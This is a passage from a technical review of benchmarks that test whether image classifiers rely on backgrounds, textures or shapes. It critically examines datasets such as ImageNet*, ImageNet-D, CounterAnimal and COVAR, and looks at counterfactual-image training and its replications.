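| ImageNet | 22% | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 37% | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 23% | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The version with by far the highest shape bias has the worst error score. It does better than the ordinary network on noise, but much worse on defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. The version trained on both sets has a moderate shape bias and the best error score. The last version, which Geirhos and colleagues call Shape-ResNet, has higher ImageNet accuracy and a lower error score than the ordinary network, although its shape bias is almost the same.

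Greater variety in the training images would explain these results better than shape bias does. Burgert and colleagues cite 2021 work by Mummadi and colleagues indicating that training on repainted images can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, a larger comparison of 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained. They found that shape bias and several other biases were not enough to predict how well a network generalizes overall. Using a single architecture strengthens the comparison, because a newer architecture could raise both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other.

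The relation between shape bias and ordinary ImageNet accuracy also depends on which models are compared. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues found that those with a lower shape bias on cue-conflict images tended to be more accurate. When they compared different designs trained in the same way, the relation was reversed. On REFINED-BIAS, the more accurate ResNet-50 versions tended to score higher for both cues, which is unsurprising because a better classifier should recognise more clear images of any kind. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether either score predicts accuracy on damaged images or new backgrounds.

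## Using generated images and sorted photographs instead of composites

Even with a good mask, a composite's light, scale and edges can clash with the new scene. A cow pasted onto a beach casts no shadow on the sand and may be taller than a nearby hut. A control such as Mixed-Same accounts for some of these flaws but doesn't make the images natural.

A tester who wants natural-looking images can have an image generator draw a cow and a beach together, so that the light, scale and edges mostly fit. However, the generator draws a different cow each time and sometimes no cow at all. The tester can instead collect real photographs of cows and sort them by background, but then can't hold the cows' pose or distance from the camera fixed.

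### ImageNet*: a learned word for each class

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion draw a picture from a written prompt. Simply putting the class name in the prompt can give badly misleading results. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified only 2% of the resulting pictures correctly. Most of the failure came from the lack of food on the plates. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion's were almost all empty. Accuracy on empty plates was 6%. When Vendrow and colleagues generated plates that resembled ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without a specified setting and 75% on grass.

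To generate plates that resemble ImageNet's, Vendrow and colleagues used Textual Inversion, which adds an invented word to the generator's vocabulary. The generator represents each word as a list of numbers. Textual Inversion pairs a class's training photographs with prompts such as "a photo of a S", where S is the new word, and adjusts only the numbers for S until the prompts fit the photographs as well as possible. If S was learned from photographs of plates, the prompt "a photo of a S in the grass" should produce an ImageNet-like plate on grass. Vendrow and colleagues learned a word for each of the 1,000 classes and called the result ImageNet*.

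If most training photographs of a class share a background, the numbers learned for the new word probably encode some of that background as well as the object. Adding snow to the prompt may not remove all of it.

#### The 23 shifts and the filter

The ImageNet* benchmark covers 23 shifts, each with its own prompt. To discard pictures that lacked the object or the shift, Vendrow and colleagues used a CLIP model, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. They kept a picture only if it scored high enough with both a caption naming the class, such as "a photo of a plate", and one naming the shift, such as "a photo in the grass".

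| What changes | Shifts | Pictures that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 93% |
| Background | Grass, beach, forest, water, road, rocks, snow | 60–80% |
| Weather | Rain, fog | 48–59% |
| Lighting | Bright sunlight, dusk, night, studio | 61–90% |
| Colour of the object | Blue, green, red, yellow, orange | 41–60% |
| Something beside the object | A person, a flower | 30% and 62% |
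| Style | Oil painting, pencil sketch, embroidery | 33–67% |

To pass the object check, a picture had to score at least as high as the 20th percentile of real ImageNet validation photographs of its class, so about a fifth of real photographs would fail. Only 7% of the unshifted generated pictures failed, which suggests that they are more typical than real photographs, at least as measured by CLIP. To set the passing score for each shift, Vendrow and colleagues looked at a few pictures at several score levels and chose the lowest level at which all the pictures showed the shift.

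The filter removes many of the generator's mistakes, but it probably also removes good pictures in which the object is small, half hidden or otherwise hard for CLIP to recognise. Other classifiers are likely to find those pictures hard too, so the filtered set may understate how much accuracy they lose. The risk is greatest for shifts such as "a person and a plate", where 70% of the pictures failed the filter. Every picture in ImageNet* passed the CLIP filter, which may also affect the results of CLIP models tested on it.

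Because filtering left some classes with few or no pictures, Vendrow and colleagues scored each shift only on classes with at least five. They compared accuracy on these pictures with accuracy on unshifted generated pictures of the same classes. As with Mixed-Same, the control images share the test images' artificial flaws, so the difference in accuracy is mostly due to the shift.

#### What the crowdworkers checked

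Vendrow and colleagues also had people check pictures for five of the shifts (night, blue, beach, snow and sketch). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures. In one task they selected every picture that contained a given class, and in another they selected every picture that showed a given shift. Five workers judged each grid.

The workers selected ImageNet* pictures more often than pictures from Bing, both as showing the object and as showing the shift. Pictures retrieved from LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, showed the shift about as often as ImageNet* pictures but more often lacked the object. Filtering with CLIP improved the results on both tasks.

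Checking for the object and the shift in separate tasks doesn't show how many pictures contain both. If 90% of a set contains the object and 90% shows the shift, the share with both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. To measure that share, a tester has to check each picture for both. Only the CLIP filter checked the other 18 shifts, which include most of the backgrounds.

#### Shifts that better classifiers handle better

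Vendrow and colleagues tested many ImageNet classifiers on every shift. They measured the average loss of accuracy and the slope, which is how much accuracy under the shift rises for each point of accuracy on unshifted pictures. Water backgrounds and studio lighting caused similar losses, but the slope was steeper for water. In general, background shifts had steeper slopes than lighting shifts. Better ImageNet classifiers therefore tended to do better on new backgrounds, as they did on ImageNet-9, but their advantage was smaller under unusual lighting.

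### ImageNet-D: keeping only the failures

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion with ordinary class names to generate images of 113 kinds of object that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet. They combined each object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field", "a knitted backpack" and "a backpack made of leather".

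CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 96% of the generated background pictures and 94% of the texture and material pictures, compared with 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. To make a harder test, Zhang and colleagues kept only the pictures that all four surrogate models (three CLIP models and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50) misclassified. After people checked the pictures, 4,835 remained, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material.

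ResNet-101 scored 12.6% on this set, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet, and CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 21.9%, compared with 68.0%. Neither was among the surrogate models used to choose the pictures, so the pictures are also hard for other models.

#### How generator errors multiply

Selecting only the images that surrogate models misclassify concentrates the generator's mistakes. Suppose a generator draws 10,000 pictures and 200 of them show the wrong object. All four surrogates will probably be marked wrong on those 200, because they correctly name the object shown and the label is wrong. If all four also misclassify 2% of the 9,800 good pictures, the selected set contains 196 real failures and 200 label errors, so the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to about 50%.

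Human checks are therefore much more important for ImageNet-D than for an unselected set. Graduate students checked the pictures first. Ten Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether they could recognise the named object in each picture and whether the object shown could be used as one. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who missed planted test pictures or contradicted themselves on repeated ones, and they report 91% agreement on a sample.

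These questions are lenient because a worker told to look for a ladle may recognise one in a picture where nobody would have named it unprompted. The classifier has to choose a label without that hint, so some of the remaining pictures may be ambiguous even though their labels are defensible.

#### How selection lowers the score

Zhang and colleagues also selected ordinary ImageNet photographs that the surrogate models got wrong. The table compares these photographs with ImageNet-D by testing one CLIP model and two models that answer questions about pictures.

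| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs the surrogates got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated pictures are about as good as photographs for finding failures that models share. The table also shows that selection alone can produce accuracies as low as ImageNet-D's, without any unusual background or texture. The selected photographs are even harder, though mislabelled photographs may account for part of that. The drop from 68.0% to 21.9% therefore doesn't measure how much CLIP relies on background. A better measure would compare unselected pictures of the same objects on usual and unusual backgrounds.

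The question-answering models' scores aren't comparable with those of classifiers that choose from a long list, because Zhang and colleagues gave these models only two options, the right class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked as most likely. Random guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA's 49.7% is no better than chance, and its 36.3% on materials is worse. The wrong option evidently misled LLaVA, which also uses a CLIP model to process images.

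Selection can also hide differences between training methods. A ResNet-50 scored 10.2% on ImageNet-D, and versions trained with four kinds of image alteration, including Stylized-ImageNet, scored between 8.8% and 10.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the alterations don't help. But a ResNet-50 was one of the surrogates, so the set consists of pictures that ResNet-50s tend to get wrong. With so few right answers, the test might miss a real improvement on ordinary pictures.

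### Finding harmful cues in ImageNet photographs

Before sorting real photographs by a cue, a tester has to know which cues matter. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus and colleagues looked for such cues in a trained ImageNet network. For each class, they separated the signals in the network's last layers into components, and people looked at the photographs that most strongly activated each one. Some components responded to something other than the object. The researchers called such a cue harmful if the network still assigned the class's label to photographs that contained the cue but not the object, such as labeling a bird feeder as a hummingbird.

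This criterion uses unedited photographs and needs no outlines. It shows that a cue is enough to produce the wrong answer, but not how often the network depends on that cue when the object is present.

*From What to How* (2025) reuses 50 of the cues in a test of another model, CLIP. The score is the probability that the model rates a real picture of the class above a distracting picture without the object. CLIP withstood these visual cues better than ordinary classifiers built on a single linear layer, but did worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture.

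#### Removing one patch at a time

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) look for cues in individual photographs. A vision transformer (ViT) divides a picture into square patches and processes each as a *token*. A 224 × 224-pixel picture with 16 × 16-pixel patches has 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A transformer can also process fewer tokens, so a tester can delete a patch instead of covering it with grey or noise, which might itself confuse the model.

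Kang and colleagues start with a correctly classified photograph and delete each token in turn. The influence of token k is the fall in the model's confidence in the right class:

z_k = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token k

They then compare tokens inside the object's bounding box with those outside it, using two scores:

A-TSI = average influence outside the box / average influence inside it

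M-TSI = highest influence outside the box / highest influence inside it

The Token Spuriosity Index (TSI) divides the influence of tokens outside the object's box by the influence of tokens inside it, so a value above 1 means that the outside matters more. The A-TSI uses average influence, and the M-TSI uses the maximum. Suppose the average influence is 0.001 outside the box and 0.004 inside, which gives an A-TSI of 0.25. If one outside token covers a watermark and has an influence of 0.06, while the highest influence inside is 0.02, the M-TSI is 3. The A-TSI alone would suggest that the model uses the object, so the M-TSI is needed to detect the watermark's influence.

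On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that models of the same design relied on outside cues to substantially different degrees, depending on how they were trained. In some classes, several models relied strongly on such cues for many photographs, and the cues were often watermarks or background features.

The method works better for small cues than for widespread ones. If grass covers 100 tokens, deleting any one leaves 99, and the model's confidence may hardly change even if the model relies on the grass. Deleting groups of tokens would help. The bounding box also includes some background at its corners, and the method counts any reliance on that background as reliance on the object.

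#### Hard ImageNet

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) covers 15 ImageNet classes, such as ski, snorkel and hockey puck, for which networks rely strongly on cues around the object. It includes masks that mark the object's pixels, so a tester can erase the object and measure how often the classifier still predicts its class. If the classifier predicts "hockey puck" as often without the puck as with it, cues such as the ice and players are enough for that prediction.

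Erasing only the object's pixels leaves its outline, as with the black silhouettes in ImageNet-9, so covering the whole bounding box is safer for elongated objects such as skis. Hard ImageNet's classes were chosen because their surroundings give strong cues. This makes the dataset good for checking whether a training method reduces reliance on surroundings, but its average is a poor guide to the other 985 classes. It also tests whether a classifier can identify the class from the surroundings alone, whereas a background shift tests whether it can recognize the object in unfamiliar surroundings.

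### CounterAnimal: sorting animals by background

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset to find backgrounds that mislead CLIP. They argued that existing variants of ImageNet mostly capture the cues that ImageNet-trained networks rely on, whereas CLIP was trained on different images and may rely on different cues.

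They built the set in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife photographs, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed photographs by hand if the animal was wrong, unclear, largely hidden or too small.
3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph with one of 14 terms, such as snow, grass, water or sky.
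4. They ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION images, and kept the classes where its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model used to select the photographs recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Later work often calls the easy group "common" and the hard group "uncommon". *SwordBench* (2026), for example, uses the common photographs for training and the uncommon ones for testing. However, the groups are based on the model's accuracy, and nobody counted how common each background is.

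| Model | Trained on | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION, 400 million images | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's images | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion images | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, a filtered collection | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
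| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every model that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard photographs. Performance generally dropped less for larger CLIP models and for those trained on carefully filtered images, but training on more images without better filtering didn't reliably help. When studying these trends, Wang and colleagues left out models that shared the selecting model's design or training images, which avoids the most obvious bias.

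They also conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to the cues in this set. That is true of the set, but they chose the groups so that a CLIP model's accuracy would differ between them. A set chosen with an ImageNet network might favour CLIP in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show which family relies less on backgrounds in general.

Chance also affects the selection. The groups average about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs per animal. If a model were right half the time on both backgrounds, its measured accuracy on samples of this size would still differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds makes such differences more likely. Chance can't explain gaps as large as the vultures', but some of the average gap may come from which photographs happened to be in each group. Testing the same backgrounds on new photographs,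 as Li did with the hardest pairing, would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

### Does the background cause CounterAnimal's gap?

A flamingo in water may be wading, while one against the sky is flying, and the pose alone may make the bird harder to recognise. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) raise this problem in *Concept Regions Matter* and try to measure which errors come from the background.

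One study tested CLIP ViT-B/16 and traced each wrong answer to a part of the photograph. Its method groups similar patches into clusters, hides one cluster at a time from the model, and records how much the match between the picture and the predicted class weakens. This produces a map of the regions that support the answer. If the map overlaps more with the background than with the object, the study counts the error as background-driven. For the other errors, the language model GPT-4o judges whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do.

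CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background accounted for nearly the same share of errors in both groups (6.2% and 7.3%). Across the set, 60.4% of errors were confusions between similar-looking classes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs is a poor measure of a model's reliance on the background.

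The 6.2% and 7.3% are shares of errors, and the classifier makes more errors on hard photographs. As a share of all photographs in each group, background-driven errors rise from 2.0% for easy photographs to 3.4% for hard ones. This increase of about two thirds accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups, or roughly a tenth.

Even this may be too low, because a map of where the evidence lies doesn't show what would have changed the answer. Suppose a model gives "polar bear" and "brown bear" nearly equal scores for a polar bear, and grass in the background puts "brown bear" ahead. Most of the support for "brown bear" still comes from the animal, so the method counts the error as a confusion between similar classes. But the model would have classified the same bear correctly on snow, so the grass caused the error. Only changing the background can reveal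 this. The objection shows that background doesn't explain all of CounterAnimal's gap, but the method's own estimate of a tenth is closer to a minimum than to a full measure.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separately supports the objection. It applies OCCAM, a method that uses a mask to isolate the object before classification. For some CLIP models the gap between common and uncommon photographs hardly changed, staying at around 10 points for one and 6 for another. If the gap remains after the background is removed, much of it must come from something about the animals or the way people photographed them.

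### COVAR: controlled variants of the same photograph

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to vary these factors separately. They started with 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, slugs, dishwashers and submarines. They then used Emu2, an image-editing model, to make 20 versions of each photograph with different backgrounds, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track, and instructed it to leave the object unchanged. This gives 33 × 50 × 20 = 33,000 pictures.

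Each of the 33,000 starting pictures has 11 further variants: four with a smaller object, two from new viewpoints, two mirrored (left to right and top to bottom), and one each that is shifted, cropped and rotated. Including the starting pictures, the total is 396,000. Stable Diffusion makes the object smaller by extending the scene outwards, so those variants also have more background.

COVAR preserves the original object better than ImageNet* does, because it edits a photograph instead of drawing a new one. But it depends on Emu2 following the instruction, and Agarwal and colleagues don't report having people check that the animal or object was unchanged. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average from the original photographs to the new backgrounds, and any damage from editing could account for part of that drop. Having Emu2 redraw each object's usual kind of background would provide a control.

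The drop in accuracy varied widely between classes. Accuracy hardly fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

#### Results for 18 CLIP models

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP-type models, including SigLIP models, which are trained somewhat differently. Accuracy ranged from 47.9% to 65.2% on the new backgrounds, from 21.8% to 36.7% after the change of viewpoint, and from 22.1% to 39.3% with smaller objects. Mirroring the images left to right, shifting them and cropping them had little effect. The table shows six of the models. The number after the slash in a model's name is the patch width in pixels.

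| Model and training images | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Accuracy, smaller objects | Background's share of errors, new backgrounds | Background's share of errors, smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7% | 27.2% | 14.2% | 30.5% |
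| ViT-bigG/14, LAION | 61.6% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN (378-pixel input) | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

Shrinking the object raised the background's share of errors for every model and roughly doubled it for most. This agrees with Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, where foreign backgrounds hurt the classification of small objects far more than that of large ones.

A change of viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much but left the share of errors driven by the background nearly the same. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat viewpoint as a general weakness rather than a problem of spurious cues. As with CounterAnimal, the number of background-driven errors can grow even when their share of all errors is stable. For ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, they rose from 5.9% of all pictures to 11.9% when the viewpoint changed, because the model made almost twice as many errors overall.

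Agarwal and colleagues recommend smaller patches and carefully selected training images. When the object was small, the background caused a smaller share of errors in models with 16-pixel patches than in comparable models with 32-pixel patches. The evidence on training images is mixed. The ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp, a filtered collection, had the largest share of background-driven errors of any model compared, well above the same design trained on OpenAI's images. Larger models were usually more accurate, but their remaining errors were about as likely to come from the background as those of smaller models.

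### Choosing between the three kinds of image

| | Composites | Generated images | Sorted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | High: the same object can appear on every background | Medium: the prompt sets the background, but the object and other details may change | Low: pose, distance and light can vary with the background |
| Realism | Low: light, scale and edges often clash | Medium to high, though pictures may look unusually typical | High |
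| Label errors | Few if the cut-outs are good; a bad cut can make an object unrecognisable | The generator may omit or alter the object, and selecting failures concentrates these errors | Few after checking by hand; background labels can be ambiguous |
| Cost | Low once masks exist | Low per image, but people need to check the results | High if people collect or label the photographs |

Taking new photographs to a plan improves control but costs even more. According to Zhang and colleagues, ObjectNet needed 5,982 workers.

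Composites with a Mixed-Same control are still the safest way to test whether background causes a classifier's errors, because the objects are the same in both conditions. Generated images are useful for changes that pasting can't make, such as rain, dusk or a different material. They need unshifted images from the same generator as a control, and people should check a random sample to confirm that the images show the intended object and shift. Sorted photographs show whether a problem found with artificial images also occurs in ordinary use. If a classifier loses accuracy on composites but not on real photographs with the same backgrounds, pasting may be the cause. If it loses accuracy on both, the background is a more likely explanation, since the two kinds of image have different flaws.

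## Testing classifiers trained on counterfactual images

Background and texture tests can also show whether a training method makes a classifier rely less on a cue. Some methods add training images in which the cue is no longer correlated with the label. Training on Mixed-Rand is the simplest case, and Xiao and colleagues found that it removes the BG-gap but greatly lowers accuracy on untouched photographs. Sauer and Geiger tried to avoid that loss by generating counterfactual images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and mixing them with real photographs. Other methods edit the training photographs directly.

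### How the CGN makes an image

The CGN has three generators and a fixed rule for combining their outputs. Each generator starts as a copy of BigGAN, a network that draws ImageNet-like pictures from a class label and a list of random numbers. Sauer and Geiger then train each copy to produce only one part of the picture:

- The shape generator outputs a mask m, with values near 1 where the object is and near 0 elsewhere. It relies on U2-Net, a network that finds the most prominent object in a picture. The training penalises in-between values, as well as objects that cover less than 10% or more than 90% of the picture.
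- The texture generator outputs a picture f that the object's surface fills from edge to edge. Its target is a 6 × 6 grid of small patches from the area where the mask values are highest.
- The background generator outputs a scene b without the object. Its training makes U2-Net find less and less of an object in the picture, so the object shrinks and finally disappears, and scenery takes its place.

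The rule works pixel by pixel:

x = m × f + (1 − m) × b

The pixel comes from the texture picture where m is 1 and from the background where m is 0. At the object's edge, m might be 0.9. If the texture picture has a brightness of 200 there and the background 80, the result is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 80 = 188.

During training, all three generators use the same label and random numbers, and the combined picture has to resemble what an unaltered BigGAN generates from the same inputs. After training, each generator gets its own random label and numbers. The labels "cottontail rabbit" for shape, "head cabbage" for texture and "valley" for background produce a rabbit-shaped cabbage in a valley. With 1,000 labels for each part, there are a billion combinations.

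"Shape" in these images means little more than an outline, because the mask contains no detail inside the object. Features such as eyes are part of the texture picture. Cue-conflict images keep many of the contours inside the object, so the two kinds of image separate shape from texture differently.

The generators also don't separate the parts perfectly. For a bird high in the sky, the "texture" is largely sky. Large objects can leave traces, such as a dog's snout, in the background. Sauer and Geiger don't consider this a problem because another object will cover the traces. However, a smaller object might not cover all of them. Sauer and Geiger judged the counterfactual images by eye and didn't count how many were faulty.

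### One classifier with three heads

The classifier is a ResNet-50 with three output layers, or *heads*, on top of a shared network. For the rabbit-shaped cabbage, the correct labels are "cottontail rabbit" for the shape head, "head cabbage" for the texture head and "valley" for the background head. The three labels are independent, so the cabbage texture gives no information about the shape label. A shape head that always predicted the texture label would be right on about one in 1,000 images.

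Sauer and Geiger start from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continue training it with batches of 256 real photographs and 256 counterfactual images. A real photograph has only one label, so they average the three heads' scores for it and compare the average with that label. This comparison does not prevent the shape head from using grass to recognise a cow. The heads learn to ignore the other factors only from the counterfactual images, so how well they ignore them in photographs has to be tested.

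The averaged output includes a head trained to classify the background, so the design does not make the whole classifier invariant to background. Anyone reporting a result should say whether it comes from one head or from the average.

### Shape bias and accuracy belong to different outputs

Sauer and Geiger tested each head on cue-conflict images and measured ImageNet accuracy for the average of the heads.

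| Training images | Output | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Single head | 21.4% | 76.1% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Single head | 81.4% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | Single head | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet and CGN images | Shape head | 54.8% | Not reported |
| ImageNet and CGN images | Texture head | 16.7% | Not reported |
| ImageNet and CGN images | Background head | 22.9% | Not reported |
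| ImageNet and CGN images | Average of the three | Not reported | 74.0% |

Training on CGN images clearly changes which cue a head follows, since the shape head has more than three times the shape bias of the texture head. But the 54.8% shape bias is for the shape head alone, while the 74.0% accuracy is for the average of the heads. The shape head may well be less accurate on photographs, and the average may have a lower shape bias. Training on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet gives a shape bias of 34.7% and an accuracy of 74.6% for the same output.

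The shape head is also far from invariant to texture. An invariant head would predict the texture class only by chance, which would put its shape bias close to 100%. The shape head's bias is 54.8%, so it still predicts the texture class in almost half of the images for which it predicts either the shape or the texture class. Since shape bias is a ratio, it can't show whether the head recognises more shapes than an ordinary ResNet-50 or just fewer textures.

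The background head's shape bias of 22.9% is nearly the same as the ordinary network's, but this is weak evidence of what the head has learned. The texture in a cue-conflict image also covers the area around the object, so a head that used only the background could still predict the texture class.

### Where the smaller BG-gap comes from

For backgrounds, Sauer and Geiger used ImageNet-9 and compared five versions of ResNet-50.

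| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 89.2% | 73.1% | 63.7% | 9.4 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 94.7% | 85.9% | 78.5% | 7.4 |
| ImageNet and CGN images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |

Adding CGN images more than halves the BG-gap, from 7.3 to 3.3 points, but the use of background seems to fall by less. Of the 4.0-point reduction, 2.8 points (70%) come from lower accuracy when the background fits: accuracy on Mixed-Same falls from 86.2% to 83.4%. The other 1.2 points come from higher accuracy on random backgrounds. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand rises from 78.9% to 80.1%, a gain of about 49 of the 4,050 test images.

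A classifier that stops using backgrounds should lose accuracy where they are helpful, so a loss on Mixed-Same isn't necessarily a fault. But the new classifier also loses 1.4 points on the original photographs and 2.1 on ImageNet as a whole, so some of the loss on Mixed-Same may have nothing to do with backgrounds. For example, if training on generated images had lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on every kind of image, the change in background use would account for a further loss of 1.4 points on Mixed-Same and a gain of 2.6 on Mixed-Rand. Many other divisions between these two effects would also fit the results.

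Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the background fits the object in the images being classified. Suppose a share q of the images resemble Mixed-Same and the rest resemble Mixed-Rand. The CGN classifier loses 2.8 points on the first group and gains 1.2 on the second, so it gains more than it loses overall only if 2.8 × q is less than 1.2 × (1 − q), or q is below 30%. In most ordinary photo collections, far more than 30% of the backgrounds fit.

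Ranking classifiers by the gap alone would be misleading, as in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues. The classifier trained on Mixed-Rand has almost no gap, but it is right on only 71.3% of Mixed-Rand images, compared with 78.9% for the ordinary ImageNet classifier, which has a gap of 7.3 points. Sauer and Geiger suggest that a smaller training set may explain the low accuracy. The CGN classifier has the highest accuracy of the five on Mixed-Rand, by a narrow margin.

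Its 1.2-point advantage is smaller than the differences between papers. Xiao and colleagues reported 76.3% on Mixed-Rand for their ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, 2.6 points below Sauer and Geiger's figure for nominally the same network. Comparing results from different papers therefore can't show whether a method has improved accuracy by a point or two. Sauer and Geiger give no error bars for either test, so it is also unclear how much the advantage would vary if they repeated the training.

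#### A control that exists only for digits

Another weakness of the ImageNet-9 comparison is that the CGN classifier trained for longer than the ordinary one and saw generated pictures as well as photographs. Either difference could affect the result. A suitable control would train for just as long on generated pictures in which shape, texture and background all come from the same class.

Sauer and Geiger ran a control with ordinary generated images on three versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the training images, the digit's colour or pattern indicates its class, and in two versions the background does too. In the test images, colours and patterns are random, and only the digit's shape indicates its class. The table shows accuracy on the test images.

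| Training images | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Patterned digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Originals and ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Originals and CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

On digits, training on ordinary generated images barely raises accuracy, whereas training on images with independently chosen parts raises it greatly. Choosing the parts independently must therefore account for nearly all of the improvement. ImageNet is much harder for the method because its pictures are more complex and its cues are less regular. The gain there is so small that the lack of a control using ordinary generated images matters.

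### Two replications on a small training set

Two student teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments for a reproducibility challenge. Neither had the resources to train on all of ImageNet, so both used ImageNet-mini, which has the same 1,000 classes but only about 35,000 training photographs, less than 3% of the full set. Both used Sauer and Geiger's already trained CGN to make the counterfactual images.

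Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, obtained a shape bias of 49.1% for the shape head, 20.5% for the texture head and 25.7% for the background head. The heads rank in the same order as in the original study. On ImageNet-9, their classifier scored 86.8% on the original photographs, 73.2% on Mixed-Same and 68.3% on Mixed-Rand, for a BG-gap of 4.9 points. They ran most experiments only once and call the results "indicative and not conclusive".

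The replication concludes that the trend supports the original claim, because its classifier's gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy is 4.9 points, below the ordinary classifier's 7.3. But the 7.3 is Sauer and Geiger's own figure for a network trained on all of ImageNet. The replication's classifier is 13.0 points less accurate than that network on Mixed-Same and 10.6 points less accurate on Mixed-Rand. Its gap is smaller only because it lost slightly more accuracy on Mixed-Same, where the background fits the object.

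A matched baseline would be the same ResNet-50, trained for equally long on ImageNet-mini without the counterfactual images. The counterfactual images would have helped in both respects if this baseline had a gap of 8 points and scored 65% on Mixed-Rand, but would have done nothing useful if it had a gap of 5 points and scored 70%. Without this baseline, the effect of the counterfactual images can't be separated from the effect of the smaller training set, so the replication only weakly supports the trend.

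The same problem affects another test, in which Bagad and colleagues compared their classifier with an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 on other variants of ImageNet. Their classifier did worse on all of them, scoring 11.8% against 24.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 17.2% against 19.2% on Stylized-ImageNet. It was also much less accurate on the ImageNet-mini test photographs (56.8% against 75.6%), so the smaller training set may have outweighed any benefit that relying more on shape would bring on sketches and repainted photographs.

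They also looked at individual counterfactual images and found that the shape head was often right, but that the texture and background heads outweighed it in the average. This is only an impression from examples, but it is another reason to score the shape head separately.

Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022) trained a baseline on ImageNet-mini in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, but their results are too poor to resolve the question.

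| Training images | ImageNet-mini test photographs | ImageNet-9 Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
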